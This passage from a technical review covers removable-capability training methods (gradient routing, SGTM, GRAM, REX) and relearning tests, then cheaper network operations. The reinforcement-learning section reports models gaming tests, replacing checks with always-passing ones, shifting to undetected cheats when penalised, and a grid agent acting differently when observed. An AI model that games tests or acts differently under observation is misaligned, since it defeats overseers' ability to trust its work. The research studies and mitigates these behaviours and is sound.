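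Experts used heavily across all subjects weren't indispensable either. Switching off up to 32 of the most widely shared experts gradually lowered exam accuracy by about 11 points. Salomone and colleagues call these experts redundant, which seems a little strong for a loss of that size.

The test may also have missed modules made of differently numbered experts in different layers. Each family appears to be a set of expert numbers switched off in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next.

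EMO's results show that the experts it keeps are enough for a subject, and the failure of random subsets shows that its routing identifies useful ones. But the deleted experts might also have been able to do the job. This matters for Wang and colleagues' suggestion to switch off groups associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children, which depends on what the remaining experts can still do. Testing that requires removing a family of experts rather than keeping a subset.

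## Removability: confining a capability to parameters that can be deleted

Switching off a group of experts shows only what the rest of the model can do at that moment. The remaining weights may still hold enough knowledge for a little training to bring back a capability the model has stopped showing. A capability that returns this quickly was suppressed, and it counts as removed only if the model has to learn it again almost from the beginning.

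The test is to finetune the model on the removed subject and count how much text it needs to catch up with an ordinary model. Any model can relearn a subject from enough text, so the count is usually compared with that of a model trained with data filtering, which deletes the subject from the training data. A removal method passes if its model needs at least as much text as the filtered one.

Methods that make a finished model forget usually fail this test. A common one is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It uses forget data, whose content the model should lose, and retain data, whose content it should keep. RMU finetunes the model to minimise the following quantity at one chosen layer:

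(distance of forget-data vectors from a fixed random vector)² + α × (distance of retain-data vectors from their original values)²

The first term scrambles the vectors that later layers receive when the text is about the forbidden subject, and the second protects everything else. The model then answers questions about that subject badly, but much of the knowledge may still be in its weights.

Data filtering is more thorough, but it requires a new training run for every version of the model and a label for nearly every document that touches on the subject. The methods below are meant to get the same result from one run with fewer labels.

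### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing before training where a network will store a subject. They set aside some of its neurons, confine the learning from forget data to them, and delete them afterwards. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the training program multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form:

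change in a weight = −step size × mask × gradient

For a forget example, the mask is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for the others, so training on that example updates only the removable weights. The router in a mixture of experts instead determines which weights compute an answer.

If the labels were complete, a developer could filter the data instead, so gradient routing is interesting mainly because it can also work when many forget examples are unlabeled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and a very small network is enough to show how it might happen.

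Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons, each with one weight, and one of the neurons can be removed. The input is 1, both weights start at 0, and the correct output for forget examples is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is the error. A labelled forget example changes only the removable weight, and an unlabelled one changes both weights by the same amount. If the two kinds of example alternate and the steps are small, the removable weight grows twice as fast as the other. Learning stops when the weights add up to 5, with the removable weight at about 3.33 and the other at about 1.67.

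Deleting the removable neuron leaves an output of 1.67. If a developer filtered out the labelled half of the data instead, the network would still learn to output 5 from the unlabelled half. Absorption works here because the removable neuron also runs on unlabelled examples and reduces the error on them, which leaves less for the other neuron to learn.

The effect also appears in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined the learning from one token, "California", to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never applied the mask to those tokens.

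They then tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. Whenever some of these stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining the model on 64 forget stories. When all the forget stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU after adjusting for its general damage to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text gradient routing was applied to.

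Deletion did serious damage in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues confined 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology texts. The effect looked selective only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. After further training on two of the biology texts, which is a very weak test of relearning, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

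### SGTM: training the rest to work alone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They divide the data into three groups and treat each differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Removable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Uses all weights | Updated | Not updated |
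| Unlabelled data | Uses all weights | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled retain data | Removable weights set to zero | Not updated | Updated |

The method in the last row trains the rest of the model to work without the removable weights, so deleting them should disrupt the model less. The unlabelled group can be large. In the main experiment, it contained 90% of the text outside the forget data.

SGTM also fixes two problems with the earlier method, which masked the error signal at a neuron's output. The outer-product formula implies that this masking stops updates to the weights leading into the neuron, but not to the weights in the next matrix that multiply its output. The masking also stops the signal from passing back through the neuron to earlier layers, which disturbs their training. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

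Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. They compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter discarded only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

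To measure relearning, they finetuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The ordinary model's training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To relearn the subject, the model needed about two thirds of that amount after SGTM and about a tenth after RMU.

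A model that is worse at everything would also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues stopped the filtered runs early, when their loss on general text was about the same as SGTM's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been erased only superficially. Most of the removal still looks real by this test.

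SGTM reduces general ability somewhat. An ordinary model could have reached the same loss on general text with 5% less compute, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The problem is larger for a developer who hopes to keep a full version for trusted users, because even before deletion the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, presumably because so few weights were trained on biology articles. A looser mask with a larger removable part reduced the gap to 30%, but the model also kept more biology knowledge after deletion.

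### GRAM: several versions from one run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model that can be served with or without several subjects. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each feedforward layer for every restricted subject:

layer output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

The core runs on every token. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. These values depend on the label of the batch during training, and afterwards the developer, rather than a learned router, chooses them for each group of users.

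Each batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core with a set probability, which was 50% in the main experiment. Updating the core more often teaches the model more virology but leaves more of that knowledge outside the module. The separation is deliberately incomplete, and it relies on the module to learn most of what is specific to virology. Some general batches also switch on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

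Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of learning, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute:

compute ratio = compute at which an ordinary model reached this loss / the ordinary model's total compute

If the model without its virology module predicts virology as well as an ordinary model did 40% of the way through training, its ratio is 0.4. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject the model keeps and 0 for every subject it loses. Even filtering can't reach 0, because general language skills help to predict any text. In a test on children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen one category of story had a ratio of 0.65 on it, and GRAM had 0.61. On the categories each model was supposed to keep, the filtered model averaged 0.96 and GRAM averaged 0.95.

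The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. Filtering needs five training runs to produce five versions, one with general knowledge only and one for each added subject. GRAM produced all five in a single run with similar compute ratios, which accounts for its fivefold saving. Any combination of the four modules can be switched on, so the same run provides 16 versions. The saving is relative to training separate filtered models, and GRAM doesn't reduce the compute needed to train one ordinary model.

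When the labels were complete, a simpler method did about as well as both filtering and GRAM on the five versions. Roland and colleagues trained one model on general text, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA for each subject. This also took about as much compute as one training run. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, because the separately trained LoRAs interfered with each other.

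GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's score on the retained subject at 5 billion didn't fit the trend. For both methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on virology mostly by learning general language, while large ones learn more virology-specific knowledge that they can't get elsewhere. If they are right, removal should become more complete in larger models.

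The relearning results are harder to interpret because every model, whatever its size, received the same 0.5 million tokens of each removed subject. That is little more than 1% of the virology text in the 800-million-parameter experiment, and at 5 billion parameters it would be about 0.2%. Larger models recovered less, but part of that improvement must come from the test becoming relatively weaker as the models grow. Roland and colleagues say that the budget represents a limited adversary and that a larger budget should partly restore the subject even in a filtered model. The Wikipedia experiment used relearning budgets in the tens of millions of tokens, so it is stronger evidence of removal, though in a much smaller model.

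### REX: moving knowledge after training

SGTM and GRAM apply from the start of training, so neither helps a developer whose model already knows the dangerous material. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move such knowledge inside a finished mixture of experts. Their method, relocating into removable experts (REX), works as follows:

1. In each layer, count how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and scale down the outputs of the originals.
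2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the copies and the router. General text can't use the copies at all, and it updates only the original experts and the router.
3. Add penalties that push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the copies, then apply RMU to clean up what remains.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. A cleaned-up Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.8% on the biology questions with the copied experts in place and 32.4% without them, a drop of 48.4 points. Removing the copied experts also lowered its score on MMLU, the general exam, by 2.9 points, which left it 5.2 points below the original model's score before the relocation and clean-up.

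They then finetuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. REX's score on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best of the nine competing unlearning methods, a standard version of RMU, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The difference is large, but it depends on the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back, finetuned the full model, and deleted the experts again at the end. Their other experiments separate the effects of deletion, clean-up and this ordering. These are the WMDP biology scores for three models:

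| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Clean-up only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Clean-up only, then finetuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Experts deleted, then clean-up, then finetuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Finetuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

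Deleting the experts without the clean-up left all three models well above 60%. Relocation had therefore put a usable copy of the knowledge in the new experts but left much of it in the old weights. The clean-up accounts for most of the apparent removal, and when it was used alone, little of its effect remained after finetuning.

The sixth row applies to anyone who downloads the public model, because they don't have the deleted experts to put back before finetuning. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, finetuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the clean-up, even though Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the finetuning data. In these two models, the clean-up evidently suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

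The deletion itself had a lasting effect. An original model finetuned the same way scored 84.0% on Qwen3.5, 84.5% on Intern-S2 and 78.8% on Gemma 4, so the public models remained about 20 to 23 points lower. The choice of experts also mattered. On Intern-S2, before any clean-up, deleting the copies left the score at 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. REX therefore removes some of the hazardous knowledge, but much less than its headline figures suggest.

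The finetuning also tested only whether the knowledge would return by accident. Someone trying to restore it would train on biology, as Shilov and colleagues did, and would probably recover more of it.

Removal worked better for cybersecurity. The three public models scored about 36% after finetuning, compared with 51% to 59% for the original models finetuned the same way. The original models had lower scores to begin with, so there was less to remove.

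### Whether the method needs experts

In these experiments, control comes from a rule about which training data can update which parameters, and the rule works with several kinds of parameters. SGTM applies it to a few neurons and an attention head in a dense transformer, and GRAM applies it to added modules with no learned router. FlexOlmo's opt-out depends on a similar rule. An ordinary mixture of experts has separate experts but no such rule, so every expert learns from whatever the router sends it.

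Experts are still a convenient place to confine a capability because they are already separate blocks that a developer can add or delete. In REX, the router continues to direct hazardous text to the removable experts during the developer's own finetuning, which explains how that finetuning can add little hazardous knowledge to the rest of the model.

Separating experts too strictly can also prevent absorption. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own expert and runs only that expert on the domain's text. DEMix sent unlabelled forget stories to the retain expert, which had to learn them without the forget expert running. Deleting the forget expert removed nothing unless every forget story had a label. In the two-neuron example, this would be like running only the permanent neuron on unlabelled examples, so its weight would have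 to reach 5 by itself.

Confining new updates also does little to make knowledge removable if it is already spread through a model. When Jin and colleagues used only the gradient mask on Intern-S2, without the penalties on the router or the rule that keeps general text away from the copies, the model scored 68.4% after deletion. The complete relocation procedure lowered the score only to 64.3%.

### Missing labels and shared knowledge

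Labelling is difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would delete more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would delete less but miss more of the hazardous text.

To measure how well absorption compensates for missed text, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and removed Spanish. They define leakage as

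leakage = forget tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled forget tokens in training

The training data for the 64-million-parameter model included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is too small for us to infer much about models thousands of times larger.

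They also measured the gradients directly by running Spanish text through the trained model without any mask. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were much larger in the removable part than elsewhere. Unlabelled Spanish therefore tends to update the weights that already handle Spanish, as absorption predicts.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage on more realistic subjects. When half the data had no labels, GRAM's average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This advantage is probably the best reason for a developer who needs only one version of a model to prefer gradient routing to filtering. If that developer has good labels, filtering is simpler and damages the model less.

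Biology is much harder to separate from neighbouring fields than English is from Spanish. A model needs much of the same knowledge to explain a vaccine as to explain a pathogen, so removing one can damage the other. SGTM preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than strict filtering did, but still lost a good deal. In those fields, the SGTM model was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute, compared with 67% less for the strict filter and 7% less for the weak one.

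In REX's biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects account for 57% to 75% of the decline in the MMLU score, though they make up only 15% of the benchmark. The small change in the overall score therefore understates the loss for anyone who wants to ask the public model about medicine.

Removal also can't prevent a user from supplying the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model, like one trained on filtered data, could use dangerous information pasted into a prompt. They present SGTM as one of several layers of defence.

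### Habits and goals

Unlike a topic, which appears in recognisable documents, a habit such as cheating can appear in any task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a habit can also be confined to parameters that can be deleted. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

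Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to each feedforward layer of a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a program called a monitor checks each answer for cheating. Flagged answers update only the removable neurons, with their gradient doubled, and all other answers update both sets. AdamW's rescaling would largely cancel the doubling, so they calculate the rescaling from the gradients before masking. They also train the permanent neurons alone on separate programming problems that offer no opportunity to cheat.

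In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number and return a solution and a function that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced test.

When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers in the usual way, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers during training, but cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero once they deleted the removable neurons. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had before training. The mask was necessary, because when both sets of neurons learned from every answer, the cheating rate was still about 22% after deletion.

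Cheating methods that the monitor couldn't detect never became common under GRAFT, probably because the flagged method still earned the full reward during training, which left little incentive to find another. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating, GRAFT did no better than a simpler method that adds a special prompt during training and removes it afterwards.

The evidence from larger models is limited. GRAFT also prevented cheating in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate coding transcripts, some of which contained cheating. The other reinforcement-learning tests used a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. In one, the model had to answer simple questions without adding words like "indeed" to earn extra reward.

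Cloud and colleagues had earlier tried to separate two goals in an agent moving around a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the training program could only sometimes detect which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when it was being observed. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost when observed and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. With gradient routing, observed visits to the diamond and the ghost updated separate experts. Using only the diamond expert, the agent did as well with 5% of squares observed as agents trained by the other methods did with 30%.

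These goals were easy to separate because reaching the diamond and reaching the ghost are different events, and either expert could guide the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues warn that what remains after deletion won't always behave coherently. A broad goal, such as gaining a user's approval, would probably affect nearly every answer a model gives, so developers couldn't pick out a small set of examples to assign to the removable part.

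## Alternatives to matrix multiplication: cheaper operations

Experts, memory layers and removable modules change which weights a token uses or updates, but most of them still calculate with matrix products. Researchers have also tried to make the operation itself cheaper, in four quite different ways:

- Faster algorithms, from Strassen's in 1969 to its recent successors, compute the same product with fewer multiplications (7 instead of 8 for two 2-by-2 matrices), so they leave the network itself unchanged.
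- Structured matrices keep the product but have fewer free entries.
- Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or +1, turn multiplications into additions and subtractions.
- Logic gates and lookup tables replace the arithmetic with operations on single bits.

### Structured matrices

A dense matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million entries, and training can set each one separately. A structured matrix has far fewer values that training can set, and they combine in a fixed pattern.

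Dao and colleagues proposed one such pattern, the Monarch matrix, in 2022. The layer arranges its 4,096 inputs in a square of 64 rows and 64 columns. It multiplies each row by a separate 64-by-64 matrix, then does the same to each column of the result. The first step mixes the numbers within each row and the second mixes them within each column, so each output can still depend on every input. The 128 small matrices have 524,288 entries in total, 1/32 as many as the dense matrix, and the arithmetic falls by the same factor. However, the layer can represent only some of the matrices that a dense layer can.

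Each small product is dense, which suits graphics processors. Dao and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and an image transformer trained about twice as fast as their dense versions, with comparable quality.

Block tensor-train matrices follow the same two steps but pass several numbers per position between them instead of one, which adds parameters and arithmetic. Potapczynski and colleagues (2024) compared many such structures. The best ones had full rank, so they lost no direction of the input, and had as many separate weights per FLOP as possible.

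A mixture of experts can go further in that direction, because it stores weights that a given token doesn't use at all. Potapczynski and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas in BTT-MoE, which puts experts inside every matrix of the model, including attention's, instead of only in the feedforward layers. They reported that it needed substantially less compute than both dense layers and a standard mixture of experts. However, the language models in both studies were about the size of GPT-2, which had between 0.1 and 1.5 billion weights. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in today's much larger models.

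### Ternary weights

A ternary weight is +1, 0 or −1, so a processor can add, skip or subtract each input instead of multiplying it. For example, weights of (+1, 0, −1) on inputs of (3, 5, 2) give 3 − 2 = 1.

BitNet b1.58, a design from Microsoft, gets its ternary weights by rounding ordinary ones. It divides each weight in a matrix by their average size, then rounds the result to −1, 0 or +1, whichever is nearest. Weights of (0.6, −0.1, −0.5) have an average size of 0.4. Dividing them by 0.4 gives 1.5, −0.25 and −1.25, which round to +1, 0 and −1. The layer then multiplies its result by the average size, 0.4, so the inputs above give 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the original weights.

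Rounding is a problem for gradient descent because a tiny change to a weight of −0.1 leaves the rounded weight at 0 and the loss unchanged. The training program therefore calculates the gradient as if it had not rounded the weights, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. It applies the gradient to the precise weights, then rounds them again for the next step. In the example, the middle weight has to move from −0.1 to about −0.22 before its rounded value changes to −1. A program that stored only the ternary values would lose the small updates in between.

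Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, trained a model of this kind with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. They compared it with models of similar size that use 16-bit weights. The memory figures leave out the table of word vectors, and the times are for a computer's main processor:

| Model | Training tokens | Memory | Time per token | Estimated energy | Average of 16 tests |
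|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4 trillion | 0.4 GB | 29 ms | 0.028 J | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 2.6 GB | 65 ms | 0.347 J | 55.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 3.2 GB | 67 ms | 0.425 J | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 2.0 GB | 48 ms | 0.258 J | 44.9 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.4 GB | 41 ms | 0.186 J | 43.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 GB | 124 ms | 0.649 J | 42.1 |

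BitNet's average score was within about a point of Qwen2.5's, and it used less than a sixth of the memory. It was slightly better on GSM8K (58.4 vs. 56.8) and clearly worse on MMLU (53.2 vs. 60.3). The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights.

Developers can also compress an ordinary model after training. Qwen2.5 with 4-bit weights needs 0.7 gigabytes, which makes BitNet's memory advantage much smaller. BitNet averaged 55.0, and the better of two compressed versions of Qwen2.5 averaged 52.2. But these averages cover only three tests, and BitNet also beat the uncompressed Qwen2.5 on two of them.

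According to a survey, *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025), the original BitNet allowed only weights of −1 and +1. Version b1.58 added 0, which lets a neuron ignore an input. BitNet a4.8 keeps the ternary weights but stores the numbers passing between layers more compactly.

The newest ternary models are much larger. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examines 29 of them. The largest it describes as trained from scratch has 8 billion weights, and the largest converted from a finished model is a Qwen3 with 235 billion. Conversion can reduce accuracy considerably. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 converted to ternary averaged 49.8, while the much smaller BitNet averaged 60.7. Newer conversion methods may do better.

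Ternary weights suit mixtures of experts because they save memory, which mixtures of experts need a lot of. DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) has 20 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active. At 1.6 bits per weight, they would take up roughly 4 gigabytes, compared with 40 at 16 bits. DeepGrove claims the model generates over 200 tokens a second on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer.

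These savings come from moving less data, often without avoiding multiplication. Georganas and colleagues' programs for Intel processors fetch the ternary weights in compressed form, convert them to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and multiply as usual. Up to 51.5% of the weights were zero, so the team could compress them further by using one bit to mark whether each weight was zero and a sign bit only for the nonzero ones. This made generation up to 1.27 times as fast as with existing ternary programs, but it didn't help on one processor whose memory was fast relative to its eight cores.

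### The MatMul-free language model

Making the weights ternary doesn't remove every matrix product from a transformer. Attention also compares tokens' vectors with each other, and those vectors aren't ternary. In 2024, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues replaced attention too, in what they called a MatMul-free language model. It carries information from earlier tokens in a list of numbers called the state, and updates each entry separately:

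new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new information

The network calculates f, the fraction of the old state entry to keep, from the current token. If f is 0.9, the old entry is 2 and the new information is 5, the entry becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The model still multiplies single numbers, so "MatMul-free" means only that it has no ordinary matrix products. The state stays the same size however long the text gets, so the work per token stays constant.

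Zhu's team trained MatMul-free models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the 370-million-parameter version. It averaged 39.6 on six multiple-choice tests, while a transformer of the same size averaged 41.1. Guessing would score about 33, so the MatMul-free model's advantage over guessing was roughly a fifth smaller than the transformer's.

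Abreu and colleagues adapted this model to Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip that keeps weights next to the circuits that use them. They compared it with a Llama-style transformer on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA processor for portable devices, and included figures for an H100. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens, with one user at a time:

| Model and processor | Tokens generated per second | Energy per token |
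|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free 370M, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 J |
| Llama-style 400M, Jetson | 12.8 to 15.2 | 0.72 to 1.2 J |
| MatMul-free 370M, H100 | 13.2 to 13.5 | 9.8 to 10.1 J |
| Transformer 370M, H100 | 20.9 to 22.9 | 5.5 to 8.2 J |

On Loihi 2, the MatMul-free model was about three times as fast as the transformer on the Jetson and used around half the energy. On the H100, it generated text more slowly than the transformer and used more energy, but it read prompts faster once they reached 16,000 tokens.

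The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. The comparison also favours Loihi, because the MatMul-free model used 8-bit weights and the transformer on the Jetson used 16-bit ones. Abreu and colleagues found that the 8-bit version was as accurate as the original, so compressing the transformer in the same way might have narrowed the gap.

### Logic gates

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. There are 16 possible gates, because a gate returns 0 or 1 for each of four input pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and 2⁴ = 16. AND returns 1 only for 11, and XOR returns 1 when the inputs differ. In 2022, Felix Petersen and colleagues showed how to use gradient descent to train a network made entirely of these gates.

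Gradient descent needs values that can change gradually, so during training a gate accepts any number from 0 to 1. An input of 0.9 is like a 90% chance of a 1. For inputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the chance that each gate returns 1 is:

AND: a × b = 0.18

XOR: a + b − 2ab = 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74

At first the network doesn't know which gate it needs at each position. It therefore keeps 16 scores there, turns them into probabilities with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of all 16 results. If the scores are equal, the average is 0.5, because every gate has an opposite among the 16. Suppose the correct output is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each score is

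(output − correct output) × probability of the gate × (result of the gate − output)

The gradient for XOR's score is −0.5 × 1/16 × (0.74 − 0.5) = −0.0075, and for AND's it is +0.01. A gradient descent step therefore raises XOR's score and lowers AND's. After training, the program keeps the gate with the highest probability at each position and discards the other 15.

In the original design, each gate takes as inputs two randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer, and these connections never change. The last layer has a group of gates for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer whose group outputs the most ones. The finished network is an ordinary digital circuit, but that doesn't mean a person could understand it.

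Petersen and colleagues' first networks used 384,000 gates to recognise 98.5% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy benchmark on which ordinary image networks exceed 99.5%. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is harder. *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) lists published CIFAR-10 scores of 62.1% for the 2022 design and 86.3% for a 2024 version that scans the image in small windows. The 2024 version used 61 million gates, the most of any logic network listed. Ordinary networks in *ResoLUT* scored about 97%.

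There is very little evidence on how well logic gate networks handle language. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) cites a network of about 1.5 million gates that translated English into German with a BLEU score of 5. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the original transformer scored over 28 on the same benchmark in 2017.

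### Lookup tables

A lookup table extends the gate to more inputs by storing one output bit for each combination of input values. A table with four inputs has 16 entries and one with six has 64, far fewer than the memory layers discussed earlier.

Training the entries of a lookup table directly is simpler than choosing among gates. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 0.08, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.18. The output is the sum of each entry times the probability of its pair, so a table with the entries 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, the same as XOR. This takes four trainable numbers instead of a score for each of the 16 possible gates. With four inputs, the table has 16 entries, while choosing among all possible gates would take 65,536 scores.

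*WARP-LUTs* (Gerlach, Våge and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method with four numbers per gate. On CIFAR-10, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary logic gate network, and each training step took about a third as long.

Mommen and colleagues also trained the connections. Each gate input starts as a weighted mixture of possible sources, and training gradually selects one. A single layer of 8,000 gates reached 98.45% accuracy on MNIST, almost the same as the earlier network with 384,000. Two layers of 2,000 six-input tables reached 98.9%.

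Rounding the table entries to 0 or 1 reduced the accuracy of deeper networks. With six layers and fully trainable connections, it fell from 99.2% to 93.7%. Depth is difficult for logic networks in general because each layer passes on only single bits and can discard information that later layers need.

Fojcik and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by not training a logic network from scratch. They start with a trained ResNet, a standard image network with a residual stream, and replace its layers one at a time:

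1. The new layer compares each number in the residual stream with fixed cutoffs, which turns the number into a row of bits.
2. Small trees of four-input tables read some of these bits and return new ones.
3. The layer counts the ones, rescales the count, and adds it to the residual stream.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the table entries until the new layer's output resembles the old layer's and the whole network still gives the right answers.

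The residual stream keeps its whole numbers, so each layer can make a small correction without re-encoding everything as single bits. Adding a similar stream to an eight-layer logic network raised its MNIST accuracy from 61.6% to 97.8%.

These are the results for the converted networks at the standard size, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes, and on a version of the thousand-class ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide:

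| Images | Original ResNet, % correct | Lookup-table version, % correct | Number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 6.4 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 18.6 million |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 58.3 | 53.7 | 23.2 million |

These are the best CIFAR results for networks of this kind that Fojcik and colleagues know of, but the CIFAR-10 model needs about 13 billion gate operations per image, over 200 times as many as the 61-million-gate network. It also still adds whole numbers and does some multiplication to rescale the counts, so it doesn't use logic operations alone.

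Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, caution that nobody has yet shown that tables alone can replace a large image network or transformer from end to end. They study another advantage of tables, resistance to memory errors. If radiation flips one bit of an ordinary weight, the weight can become enormously larger, whereas a flipped bit in a table changes the output for only one combination of inputs. In their tests on small models, networks of tables stayed accurate at error rates that ruined the accuracy of ordinary networks.

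### Whether learning gets cheaper

Most of these savings apply to running a trained network. BitNet, for example, uses little memory once it is trained, but training it also requires the precise weights. Training ternary models still takes a lot of computation and requires formats such as 16-bit numbers, as Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) point out in *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*.

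Even with an ideal chip for ternary arithmetic, about a third of the multiplications in training would remain. Training a layer takes three matrix products, each with the same number of multiplications. Ternary weights remove the multiplications from the product that calculates the output and the one that passes errors back. The third product calculates the gradient of the weights by multiplying the layer's inputs by its errors, and neither is ternary.

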